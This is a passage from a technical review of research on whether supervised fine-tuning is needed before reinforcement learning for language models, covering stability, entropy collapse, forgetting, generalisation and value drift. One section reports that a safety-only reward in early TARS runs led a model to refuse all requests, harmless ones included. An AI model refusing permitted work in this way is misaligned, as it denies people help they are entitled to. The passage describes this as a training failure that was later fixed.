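DeepSeek-R1-Zero did not collapse. DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, for about 10,400 steps. Its mathematics score kept improving during training, and its answers grew much longer as it increasingly checked and revised its work.

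R1-Zero's problem was its writing, which was hard for people to follow and mixed English and Chinese within a single line of reasoning. Its reward did not depend on language, so a correct solution that mixed the two received the same reward as one in English alone. Guo and colleagues attribute the mixing to the base model, which had learned from a lot of text in both languages.

DeepSeek began R1's training with "cold-start" examples meant to fix this. They were long solutions in a readable style, and many were R1-Zero outputs that DeepSeek had cleaned up. In the first version of its report, DeepSeek also said the examples would prevent an unstable early phase of reinforcement learning. But SFT alone did not solve the language problem. DeepSeek also added a reward for the share of words in the target language, which made the reasoning more readable but slightly lowered the model's scores.

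DeepSeek tested R1 after each stage. After the cold-start SFT, it scored 71.7% on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero, which skipped SFT. On the mathematics competition it scored 59.0%, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. The first round of reinforcement learning raised that to 74.0%, still slightly below R1-Zero. The two runs differed in other ways, including the language reward, so the small gap means little. But at this scale the warm start clearly improved instruction following and readability, and there is no sign that it was necessary for mathematics.

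Reinforcement learning can work without SFT on smaller models too. In November 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released Olmo 3, which includes 7-billion-parameter "RL-Zero" models that learned mathematics, code or instruction-following through reinforcement learning from the base model. Olmo 3's public training data shows that the last part of pretraining deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning, so even this base model had already learned by imitation some of what SFT normally teaches.

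### Tasks where direct training breaks down

In *PEARL*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models to turn a planning problem described in words into equations and a working program. The model could run code, read the errors and try again, for up to eight turns. An attempt received a reward of 0.1 for using the code-running tags, 0.2 for a final program in the required layout, plus 1 if the program's result matched the known answer.

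When Lu and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B-Base, the reward began to fall after about 60 steps. They blame the model's inability to follow the output format consistently, but that would explain a slow start better than a decline. The evidence is a single reward curve. PEARL's main configuration used no KL penalty, and if the failed run shared that setting, no penalty kept the model close to its starting point when the reward began to fall.

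An instruction-tuned model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, did not have this problem. It averaged 70.4% across eight benchmarks when it went straight to reinforcement learning and 69.6% when Lu and colleagues gave it another round of SFT first. The extra SFT did raise its score on one set of complex problems from 64.0% to 76.6%. Even so, the model had evidently already received most of what it needed from SFT from its developer.

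Whether training works without SFT also depends on the task. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also started from Qwen3-8B-Base and trained it for several tasks. Reinforcement learning without SFT raised the model's score on the 2026 AIME mathematics competition from 6.5% to 25.8%, and its score on IF-Eval, a test of instruction following, from 46.0% to 86.2%. But on questions that required a search engine, the share of correctly formatted answers fell during training, and more and more answers ran into the length limit. With SFT first, the search agent's score on a standard set of factual questions rose from 13.3% to 49.9%.

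A mathematics problem requires one recognisable answer at the end, but a search agent has to write each request in a strict machine-readable form and wait for the result before continuing. Suppose a base model gets the form right 30% of the time and a question takes four requests. The model then completes the sequence in only 0.8% of attempts, and a group of eight attempts contains a complete one about 6% of the time. This is the cold-start problem, and the format causes it even if the model is capable of answering the question.

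The arithmetic explains why a search agent would learn slowly, but not why its formatting got worse. That probably happened partly because its answers grew longer, since a model that runs out of space never writes the closing tag. Wang and colleagues don't establish why the answers grew.

Their instruction-following run also shows that judging stability by the reward can be misleading. The trained skill improved, so the run succeeded by its own reward, but the model's score on AIME fell from 6.5% to zero.

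Direct training sometimes avoids collapse but achieves little. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared training with and without SFT on logic puzzles, using four base models from the Qwen3 family. For SFT, they used correct solutions written by Qwen3-8B, a model already trained as an assistant. They then trained all the models by reinforcement learning with GRPO on a different collection of puzzles. The last column gives the results for PEAR, their modified form of SFT.

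| Base model | GRPO only | SFT, then GRPO | PEAR, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2.8% | 8.4% | 13.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2.8% | 13.1% | 38.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 8.0% | 49.5% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 53.3% | 61.7% |

This is one of the clearest direct comparisons, and the models given SFT did much better. The two larger models lost far more by skipping SFT than the two smaller ones, although larger base models might be expected to need it less. But as in Bhaskar and colleagues' chat experiment, only the SFT models had a teacher, so part of their lead may come from having learned how to solve such puzzles, which has little to do with stable training.

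### Entropy collapse

Researchers often describe failed runs in terms of entropy, a measure of how undecided a model is about its next token:

$$H=-\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid h)\log\pi_\theta(v\mid h)$$

Here $h$ is the text so far and $v$ runs over every token the model could write next. The entropy is 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely and the rest are impossible, and it falls to 0.06 if one of the two has a probability of 99%.

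Reinforcement learning tends to lower entropy because it makes rewarded answers more probable and all others less probable. Some decline is a normal part of learning. Entropy collapse occurs when entropy falls too far too early, so that the model's samples are nearly identical. The model then rarely samples a better method, and GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from.

Reward can keep rising while entropy collapses, then level off well below what the model could have reached. So a falling reward, like the one in PEARL, isn't in itself a sign of entropy collapse. It also differs from the policy collapse in robot experiments, where a faulty critic made the policy worse.

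Language models have little uncertainty about most tokens. In answers from their mathematics-trained model, Wang and colleagues found that entropy was below 0.5 at 92% to 95% of positions, depending on the benchmark. When they trained the model further on other tasks, its preferred token hardly ever changed at those positions, and almost all the changes came at the few uncertain ones. For a search agent, the uncertain positions include the points where it chooses what to look up, so losing entropy there does far more damage than you would expect from the average entropy.

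SFT doesn't prevent entropy collapse. In ACLArena, Wang and colleagues used distillation to try to restore the search skills of a model that had already been through two rounds of SFT and several of reinforcement learning. They trained it to match an earlier version of itself, the teacher, on text the current model wrote. Soon every answer ran to the length limit and none had a valid format. They attribute this to a loss function that rewards the model for settling on one of the teacher's options and dropping the rest. Training became stable when they added a second loss term wherever the teacher was uncertain, to discourage the model from dropping the other options.

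Their closer analysis suggests that the model learned not to stop because the teacher gave very low probability to some of the words with which the model ended its answers. Loss of variety may have contributed, but this run could probably have failed without it.

### Failures that SFT causes

A model can learn the format of its SFT examples too well. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that output a statement of the user's intent and then label the request harmful or safe. Their SFT examples used this format, but for reinforcement learning they wanted the model to write out its reasoning first.

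The SFT model skipped the reasoning section and went straight to the intent and the label, as in its training examples. The reward was the product of four scores, one of them for format, so an answer without the reasoning section received zero reward even if the label was correct. The reward stayed close to zero for several passes through the data. The little reasoning the model produced hardly varied, which Ferrao and colleagues call an exploration collapse.

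They responded by skipping their SFT stage and training directly from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They call this the base model, although Meta had already instruction-tuned it. It followed the prompt's instructions to use the new format, an ability that came largely from Meta's SFT.

The damage was also temporary. When they trained the SFT version to the end, it reached an average F1 score of 0.826 (F1 reflects both missed harmful requests and false alarms, and 1 is the best possible score). The version without their SFT reached 0.836, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.824 to 0.847, so the two may be equally good. A few SFT examples in the new format, or partial credit for a correct label, would probably have removed the delay.

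SFT can also do harm that is harder to see, because the model looks better at first. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on puzzle solutions using many variants of the SFT loss, then gave each model the same reinforcement learning, which changed the ranking of the variants considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the variant that scored best after SFT scored worst after reinforcement learning, below even ordinary SFT.

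That variant trains only on tokens to which the model already gives a high probability. This may have made the model more consistent at what it could already do, which would raise the score immediately but leave less variety for reinforcement learning to work with. Zhang and colleagues themselves stress a mismatch between the examples and what the model would write on its own.

Zhang and colleagues' most extreme case started with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on R1's solutions. DeepSeek reported that it scored 28.9% on the 2024 AIME. After Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned it again on solutions by Qwen3-8B and then applied GRPO, it scored 1%. Test conditions differed between the two reports, but a drop this large suggests that the second round of SFT severely damaged an ability that reinforcement learning then failed to restore.

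### Which examples can the model follow?

Zhang and colleagues designed PEAR (unrelated to PEARL) to correct that mismatch. It keeps the same examples but changes how much the model learns from each token. The idea comes from off-policy evaluation, which uses data generated by one policy to estimate how another would perform.

Suppose a solution by the stronger model contains the steps A, B and C. After A, the stronger model writes B and then C with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while the model in training does so with probability only 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Ordinary SFT still teaches the model in training to write A. During reinforcement learning, it will then often write A but rarely complete the remaining steps.

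PEAR multiplies the loss on each token by a weight that compares how likely the two models are to write everything that comes after it:

$$G_t=\gamma^{\,T-t}\prod_{j=t+1}^{T}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{\pi_b(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PEAR}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the model that wrote the example, $T$ is the example's length in tokens, $y_{<t}$ is the part of the example before token $t$, and $\gamma$ is a discount of 0.999. Training treats $G_t$ as a fixed number. Ignoring the discount, the weight for step A in the example would be 0.02/0.72, or about 0.03, so the model would learn almost nothing from that step.

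In practice the effect is more gradual. A product of hundreds of ratios can easily become extremely large or close to zero, so Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35. Two unlikely tokens then reduce the weight only to 0.85, but a hundred in a row reduce it to about 0.0003. PEAR therefore gives very little weight to the beginnings of long passages that the model couldn't have written, while an occasional unlikely token has little effect.

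After the same reinforcement learning, PEAR beat ordinary SFT by an average of 4 to 6 points across mathematics benchmarks for three base models, and by more on most of the puzzles. For the damaged distilled model, the average rose from 14% to 39%. Taking later tokens into account seems to be essential, since weighting each token only by its own ratio left three of the four Qwen3 models worse at mathematics than ordinary SFT did.

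None of this favours skipping SFT. On the puzzles, even ordinary SFT beat direct training at every model size. PEAR suggests why a developer might want SFT examples close to what the base model would write. A model that needs SFT only to learn a format could learn it from its own rare successes, and would then pick up much less of another model's style than it would from answers that model wrote.

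### How much SFT is enough?

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, argue for light supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning. Their recipe, TARS, trains a model to reason about whether a request is harmful before it answers. They started with Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct, another instruction-tuned model that the paper calls "base". For SFT they collected about 3,600 examples of DeepSeek-R1 reasoning about harmful requests, without requiring the answers to be safe. The examples only had to demonstrate this kind of reasoning, because reinforcement learning would later reward safe conclusions.

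Kim and colleagues compared two amounts of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before the same reinforcement learning. The light version made three passes over the examples, and the heavy version made six with a learning rate about three times as high. The heavy version fitted the examples better and reasoned more confidently, but the light version had a better balance between resisting attacks and answering harmless questions after reinforcement learning. They attribute this to the greater variety of the light version's answers, which gave reinforcement learning more to choose from. It is unclear whether the number of passes or the learning rate mattered more, since both changed together. The comparison also had no version without SFT.

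A warm start didn't protect TARS from a badly chosen reward. In early runs, Kim and colleagues used only harmful prompts and rewarded only safety. The reward quickly reached its maximum, and the model's answers got shorter as it learned to refuse everything, including harmless requests. Adding harmless prompts and a separate reward for helpfulness solved this.

Results in mathematics suggest the opposite. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) shows that faulty baselines produced much of the reported advantage of methods that mix supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) in a single stage. Many recent methods do this, for example by adding an expert's solution to the model's own attempts, and the papers introducing them report better results than SFT followed by RL.

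They found two bugs in widely used training software. To save memory, developers split each batch of examples into smaller chunks and add up the results before updating the model. The more serious bug, which affected DeepSpeed when part of the work ran on the main processor, silently dropped every chunk except the first. The other gave every chunk equal weight, whatever its length. If a chunk of 100 tokens has an average loss of 2 and a chunk of 900 tokens has an average loss of 1, the correct average is 1.1, but the faulty code gave 1.5. Fixing both bugs raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B after SFT from 48.3 to 54.0.

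With the bugs fixed, SFT followed by GRPO averaged 57.0 on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.2 for the best mixed method. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose pretraining contained much less mathematics, the same sequence averaged 43.7 on a smaller set of benchmarks, compared with 21.5. Limozin and colleagues show that Llama gained so much because, after SFT, about 60% of its attempts already earned the reward when reinforcement learning began. With the mixed methods, it started near zero and improved slowly.

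The bugs accidentally showed what can happen with too little SFT. A model that had learned from only a fraction of each batch both started and finished reinforcement learning with a lower reward. Similarly, a learning rate ten times smaller, with batches twice as large, lowered the score by 5.5 points, although that comparison stops after SFT and so doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would have changed the gap. When people compare training with and without SFT to decide whether to skip it, the SFT model may therefore be weaker than it should be. The DeepSpeed bug dates from September 2024 and affects several popular training tools built on DeepSpeed.

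TARS and the mathematics results differ mainly in what SFT had to teach. TARS began with a model that could already converse and refuse, so SFT only had to teach it to reason before answering. In the mathematics work, Llama had to learn from some 46,000 long solutions how to solve competition problems. Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that SFT needed less than a tenth of the data budget fits TARS better than the mathematics results, because their small SFT stage mainly taught the model how to lay out its answers.

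Too much SFT is also harder to undo than too little. Wang and colleagues found that SFT typically moved a model's weights three to seven times as far as reinforcement learning did. A short run of reinforcement learning may therefore leave much of what SFT taught, including both useful formats and unwanted habits. The reversed rankings in the puzzle experiments show that a model's score after SFT is a poor guide to how much SFT to use. A better test would be to give a short trial of reinforcement learning to the untouched base model and to several checkpoints saved during SFT.

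## Does direct training preserve more abilities and generalise further?

Direct training with verifiable rewards can match the full pipeline on school mathematics, and it seems to preserve a small model's other abilities better. Whether it generalises further is much less clear. The best-known papers compare SFT with reinforcement learning as two ways to train the same model, which has often already had some SFT. Few researchers have compared reinforcement learning with and without SFT before it, which is the comparison needed to show what skipping SFT does.

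### Reinforcement learning partway through pretraining

Bansal and colleagues, a group at Harvard, ran the most thorough comparison of this kind. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints. From each checkpoint, they trained one model with GRPO alone, one with SFT alone, and one with SFT followed by GRPO. The problems came from OpenMathInstruct, a public dataset with about 23 worked solutions per problem. In the main experiment, SFT used one randomly chosen solution per problem. Reinforcement learning with GRPO used no worked solutions and rewarded only a correct final answer and, to a small extent, the right format.

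On GSM8K, direct training worked even on early pretraining checkpoints. After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, the base model solved about 2% of problems on the first attempt, and direct training raised this to about 18%. From 10 billion tokens on, direct training beat SFT alone on first attempts and matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning. The base checkpoints had eight worked examples in their prompts and the trained models had none, so the model probably learned more than how to lay out an answer.

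The 18% is a best case, though, because the reported scores come from the runs that worked. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed purely because of their random seed. Two runs from the 4-billion-token checkpoint had almost identical reward curves during training, but only one learned to solve new problems. The other earned a reward of about 10% on held-out problems, all of it for format, and its pass@32 got worse. By 10 billion tokens, these failures no longer happened.

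Direct training did less well on MATH, a set of competition problems. It improved on the base model, but at every checkpoint it scored lower than SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A model four times as large had higher scores, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning, and the gap between the two methods remained. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to the small model's pretraining helped much more, and direct training then matched SFT alone.

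This fits the theory that pretraining can supply the coverage a model would otherwise get from SFT. But the added text included about 900 million tokens of conversational solutions to MATH-style problems, so adding it was rather like moving SFT to an earlier stage. The original pretraining mix also contained FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, so even the early checkpoints had probably been trained on some answers to instructions.

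The amount of SFT data also mattered. When Bansal and colleagues used all of the roughly 23 solutions per problem for SFT, SFT followed by reinforcement learning did best on first attempts, and SFT alone did best when the model had 8 or 32 attempts. They consider one solution per problem more realistic because good solutions are expensive. That is true when people have to write them, but in mathematics a developer with access to a stronger model can sample many solutions and keep the correct ones. The comparison using one solution per problem therefore probably makes direct training look better than it should.

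### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

A model's score can rise because it solves new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers call the second case sharpening. To tell the two apart, they use pass@k with a large k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of many attempts is correct.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that training mostly made models more reliable on problems they could already solve. Models trained with verifiable rewards beat their base models on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens to hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.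 In one of the group's own runs, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The group read the base model's correct answers to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of the problems, at least one of those answers contained valid reasoning.

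When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning after SFT, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell slightly, which looks like sharpening. When they applied it directly to the same checkpoint, without SFT, both rose. They suggest this is because SFT has already shown the model solutions to the training questions, so the model has little left to discover during reinforcement learning.

I don't think the evidence supports so strong a claim.

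Yue and colleagues also skipped SFT for their mathematics models, applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5 and Llama base models. Sharpening therefore doesn't require a separate SFT stage.

The Harvard tests also stop at 32 attempts, which may be too few to detect sharpening in a weak model. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems once in a hundred tries, and after training it solves one of them half the time and never solves the other.

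| | pass@1 | pass@32 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 28% | 92% |
| After training | 25% | 50% | 50% |

The model seems to have gained abilities when measured at 32 attempts per problem, but lost some when measured at 256. The two groups' results could both be right, and sampling the Harvard models a few hundred times per problem would help to settle whether they are.

SFT raised pass@32 a good deal, and the reinforcement learning that followed reversed only a little of that gain. On GSM8K, the two routes finished with about the same pass@32 from 10 billion tokens on, so SFT did not leave the finished model with a narrower range.

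SFT can even widen the range of problems a model solves if the examples come from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's solutions, and it solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. A developer who skips SFT gives up this way of adding abilities.

Yue and colleagues tried several ways to stop the narrowing. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 helped slightly. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes its choices more random, did not restore the base model's range. A small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably, even though the penalty is supposed to keep the model close to its base. However, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning with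 a curriculum can take a model beyond its base.

Only the mathematics results are relevant to skipping SFT. For code and visual problems, Yue and colleagues mostly used instruction-tuned models, because direct training on those tasks tends to be unstable and less effective.

### Why SFT forgets more

Bansal and colleagues also tested their models on six benchmarks unrelated to mathematics. SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, whether it used one solution per problem or all available solutions. Direct training left the scores essentially unchanged. Mistral-Plus had similarly kept its base model's general knowledge.

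In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions or use tools. They used either SFT or GRPO, and produced dozens of models by varying the settings. Among models equally good at the new task, those trained with GRPO kept nearly all their old abilities, while those trained with SFT lost a lot, especially after learning mathematics.

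The amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far the model had moved from its starting point on the new task:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\left[\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\right]\right]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi$ is the trained model. A curve based on this quantity accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small image-recognition network. The distance the weights had moved predicted forgetting much less accurately.

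The crime example shows why SFT tends to move a model further. The base model gives a reasoned refusal 2% of the time, a blunt one 8%, and otherwise complies. The nearest policy that never complies keeps the two refusals in the same proportion, 20% to 80%. Its divergence from the base model, in the direction that the RLHF penalty uses, is $\ln 10\approx2.3$. SFT on reasoned refusals alone would train the model towards a policy that always gives them, which has a divergence of $\ln 50\approx3.9$. Both policies refuse every time, but the second is further from the base model because it also replaces the blunt refusals with reasoned ones.

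Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the nearest policy that always earns the reward, but real training may not. The simple gradient steps discussed earlier increasingly favoured blunt refusals, although even a policy that almost always refuses bluntly has a divergence of only about 2.5.

If forgetting depends on how far training moves a network from its starting point, SFT on the right examples should cause little forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues confirmed this in the image network, which had to show whether a digit was even or odd by naming any digit of the same parity. They worked out which correct labels would change the network least and used those for SFT. The network then forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as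 reinforcement learning itself.

Reinforcement learning also trains the model against bad answers, which SFT never does, but their tests suggest that this doesn't affect how much the model forgets. A method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused as little forgetting as GRPO. SimPO, an offline preference method that resembles DPO but has no reference model, used both good and bad answers from other sources and caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

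Skipping SFT and running offline preference training on a base model may not preserve its abilities, because the benefit seems to come from on-policy data.

*RL's Razor* doesn't test skipping SFT, because its language model experiments started from an instruction-tuned model. The Harvard study does, but its SFT runs used a learning rate 40 times that of its reinforcement learning runs, which may have caused some of the forgetting. *RL's Razor* varied such settings and still found more forgetting with SFT, so the learning rate probably doesn't explain all of it. The Harvard SFT data was also all mathematics, and a broad set of example conversations might do less damage to general abilities.

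### Doing both at once

Bansal and colleagues tried to get the benefits of both methods by applying them together. At each step, they start from the current weights $\theta$, work out one update from a batch of reinforcement learning and another from a batch of SFT examples, and apply the average:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{RL}}+\Delta_{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

Each method has its own optimiser, which scales its steps using a running record of recent gradients. If the two methods shared a record, the one with larger gradients would distort the other's steps.

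This parallel averaging had the best pass@32 at every checkpoint among the recipes that used one solution per problem, and it preserved general abilities about as well as direct training. Every recipe with a separate SFT stage lost 5 to 8 points on the general benchmarks. The SFT updates presumably teach solutions that the model would rarely find by itself, while the reinforcement learning updates keep it close to what it already does.

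However, parallel averaging had a lower pass@1 than either direct training or SFT alone. Limozin and colleagues likewise found that methods mixing SFT and reinforcement learning scored worse than a correctly implemented SFT stage followed by reinforcement learning. For a developer whose users see only one answer, pass@1 probably matters more. Parallel averaging also involves imitating examples, so it still uses SFT, though not as a separate stage.

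### "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes"

The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead. Each task had a text version and an image version.

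Chu and colleagues first gave the model some SFT. From that checkpoint they continued with either more SFT or PPO, using equal compute. These are the results under the changed rules, as success rates for the card game and accuracy per step for navigation:

| Task | Starting checkpoint | After more SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
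| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

These figures compare two ways to continue training after SFT, so they aren't evidence for skipping it. Chu and colleagues did try skipping SFT in the text version of the card game, and every run failed. The base model wrote long, rambling replies, and the checking program couldn't extract an answer from them, so there was nothing to reward. They conclude that this model needed SFT to stabilise its output format, and note that DeepSeek succeeded without SFT using a different base model.

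Starting PPO from a checkpoint with too much SFT also caused problems. The model kept applying the training rule, and reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under the new rule.

Several later papers attribute the poor generalisation to the SFT data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) attributes it to fixed prompts. If every training prompt says that a king counts as 10, a model can ignore that sentence and still answer correctly. With varied instructions and step-by-step reasoning in the examples, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the paper's decision-making tasks. Fixed prompts can't be the whole explanation, since Chu and colleagues also trained their PPO models on a single rule, and those models still improved under the other. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning changed the model less.

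*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) narrows the generalisation gap between RL and SFT in vision-language models by filtering the training data. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) argues that generalisation depends on the optimisation, the data and the model's ability, and is not a fixed property of the SFT loss.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed reply in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Unlike Chu and colleagues, they started from base models, mainly Qwen2.5-7B. They trained on mathematics and tested on twelve other tasks, including science questions and planning. Direct training with GRPO raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem matched GRPO in mathematics but did worse on the other tasks.

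That comparison gave reinforcement learning far more data, because GRPO sampled eight answers to each problem. Hou and colleagues therefore ran SFT on as many correct answers as GRPO had seen, about 39,000, and its general score came close to GRPO's. When they added about 98,000 incorrect answers to match the total number GRPO had seen, SFT matched GRPO's score. Incorrect answers may help because many of their intermediate steps are correct.

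SFT worked better on answers from the model that had gone through GRPO than on answers from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, which fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding about distance. The best mixture in the large dataset took 90% of its answers from the GRPO model and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and SFT on it generalised better than GRPO. But this recipe needs a model that has already had direct training, so it still depends on reinforcement learning.

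Hou and colleagues think that larger datasets help by including rare solution methods. They had another model label the methods in each answer and found 138, most of them rare. As the dataset grew, the trained models used the rare methods more often and solved more problems with them. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) similarly argues for varied SFT data when reinforcement learning follows.

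Some of the apparent generalisation may be due to answer format. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training, 45.7% after GRPO and 1.1% after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers. Guessing would give roughly 10%, so a score of 1.1% almost certainly means the SFT model failed to answer in the expected form. GRPO may have improved the model's ability to state a final answer more than its reasoning.

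Hou and colleagues tested direct training as a replacement for SFT. Their experiment didn't include a model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning, so it can't show whether adding an SFT stage before reinforcement learning would have helped or hurt.

### Preference training and variety

Results from mathematics, where answers can be checked, may not carry over to training on preferences. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied an older model, LLaMA 7B. They trained it to summarise Reddit posts and tested it on news articles. They also gave unfamiliar requests, some with several steps, to models trained to follow instructions. With GPT-4 as the judge, RLHF did better than SFT on both familiar and new inputs, and its advantage tended to grow as the inputs became less familiar.

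RLHF also made the answers less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared their wording, their meaning and how often they contradicted one another. The RLHF model's answers to the same prompt were much more alike than the SFT model's. By some measures, even the RLHF model's answers to different prompts were more alike.

Their RLHF models started from SFT models and were trained with a KL penalty for departing from them, so the study only shows what RLHF adds to SFT. If the reward stage causes most of the loss of variety, skipping SFT won't prevent it. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, an undated study from the research group EleutherAI, separates variety in a model's next-token predictions from variety in its complete answers, and finds that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. Skipping SFT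 could therefore preserve one kind of variety but not the other.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), an EACL workshop paper, extended Kirk and colleagues' tests to PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. It again used LLaMA 7B, with a larger Llama model as the main judge. DPO and KTO gave the most factual answers to unfamiliar prompts, but DPO's answers were often too long. PPO best balanced brevity with offering useful alternatives when it refused a request.

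Janiak and colleagues describe SFT as the weakest at staying factual on unfamiliar prompts, but their figures do not clearly support this. At a low sampling temperature, factuality scores fell between the familiar prompts and AlpacaEval by 12.5 points for KTO, 14.1 for SFT, 14.6 for DPO, 16.0 for ORPO and 17.3 for PPO. SFT therefore had the second-smallest drop, though it started from a different level. Human raters also agreed with the judge on factuality only 78% of the time.

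Every preference method except ORPO scored lower than SFT on a measure of variety in meaning. ORPO also generalised worst of the four on safety, complying with about 50% of the harmful requests in one unfamiliar set, while DPO complied with 3%. Janiak and colleagues suspect that ORPO behaved so much like SFT because its loss includes an imitation term.

Janiak and colleagues applied all four methods to a model that had already been through SFT, even though ORPO was designed to make a separate SFT stage unnecessary. They introduced safety data only in the preference stage. The study is therefore useful for choosing a preference method after SFT, but it doesn't show how any of the four would generalise from a base model.

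## Which training stage sets a model's values?

In an ordinary pipeline, SFT sets most of the opinions a model expresses, and preference training changes them little. This seems to be mainly because ordinary preference data rarely contrasts those opinions. When researchers built comparisons that did, preference training sometimes reversed what SFT had taught. Some tendencies from pretraining also survive both stages. Nearly all of the relevant experiments start preference training from an SFT model, so there is little direct evidence of what would replace SFT's influence in a model that skipped it.

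### Measuring opinions during training

*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked models' opinions across training checkpoints. The researchers removed the purely factual prompts from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts from people in 75 countries. From the rest they took 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, such as abortion, immigration and the death penalty. One question on immigration is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

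At each checkpoint, the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated how likely each answer was to support the topic, oppose it or stay neutral. (An answer of "no" to the question above counts as support for immigration.) Averaging over answers and questions gives the model's value on a topic $T$:

$$v_\theta(T)_s=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{j=1}^{50}\left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}p_{ij}(s)\right)$$

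where $p_{ij}(s)$ is GPT-4o's probability that the model's $i$-th answer to question $j$ takes stance $s$. The result is three numbers, one for each stance, that add up to one. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93% of a much larger sample.

Drift magnitude is the change in one of the three numbers between the start $t$ and the end $t'$ of a training stage:

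$$M_s=v_{\theta,t'}(T)_s-v_{\theta,t}(T)_s$$

Drift time is the fraction of the training stage that passes before the number comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value.

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-3B, a base model, on WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and GPT-3.5. In the model's answers about immigration, the neutral share rose by 0.38, while support fell by 0.12 and opposition by 0.26. The drift time was 0.09 of the training run. Training lasted about 6,000 steps with a checkpoint every 500, so this appears to be the first checkpoint, when the model had been trained on about 64,000 conversations. The change may have been faster than this method could detect.

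### SFT passes on its examples' opinions

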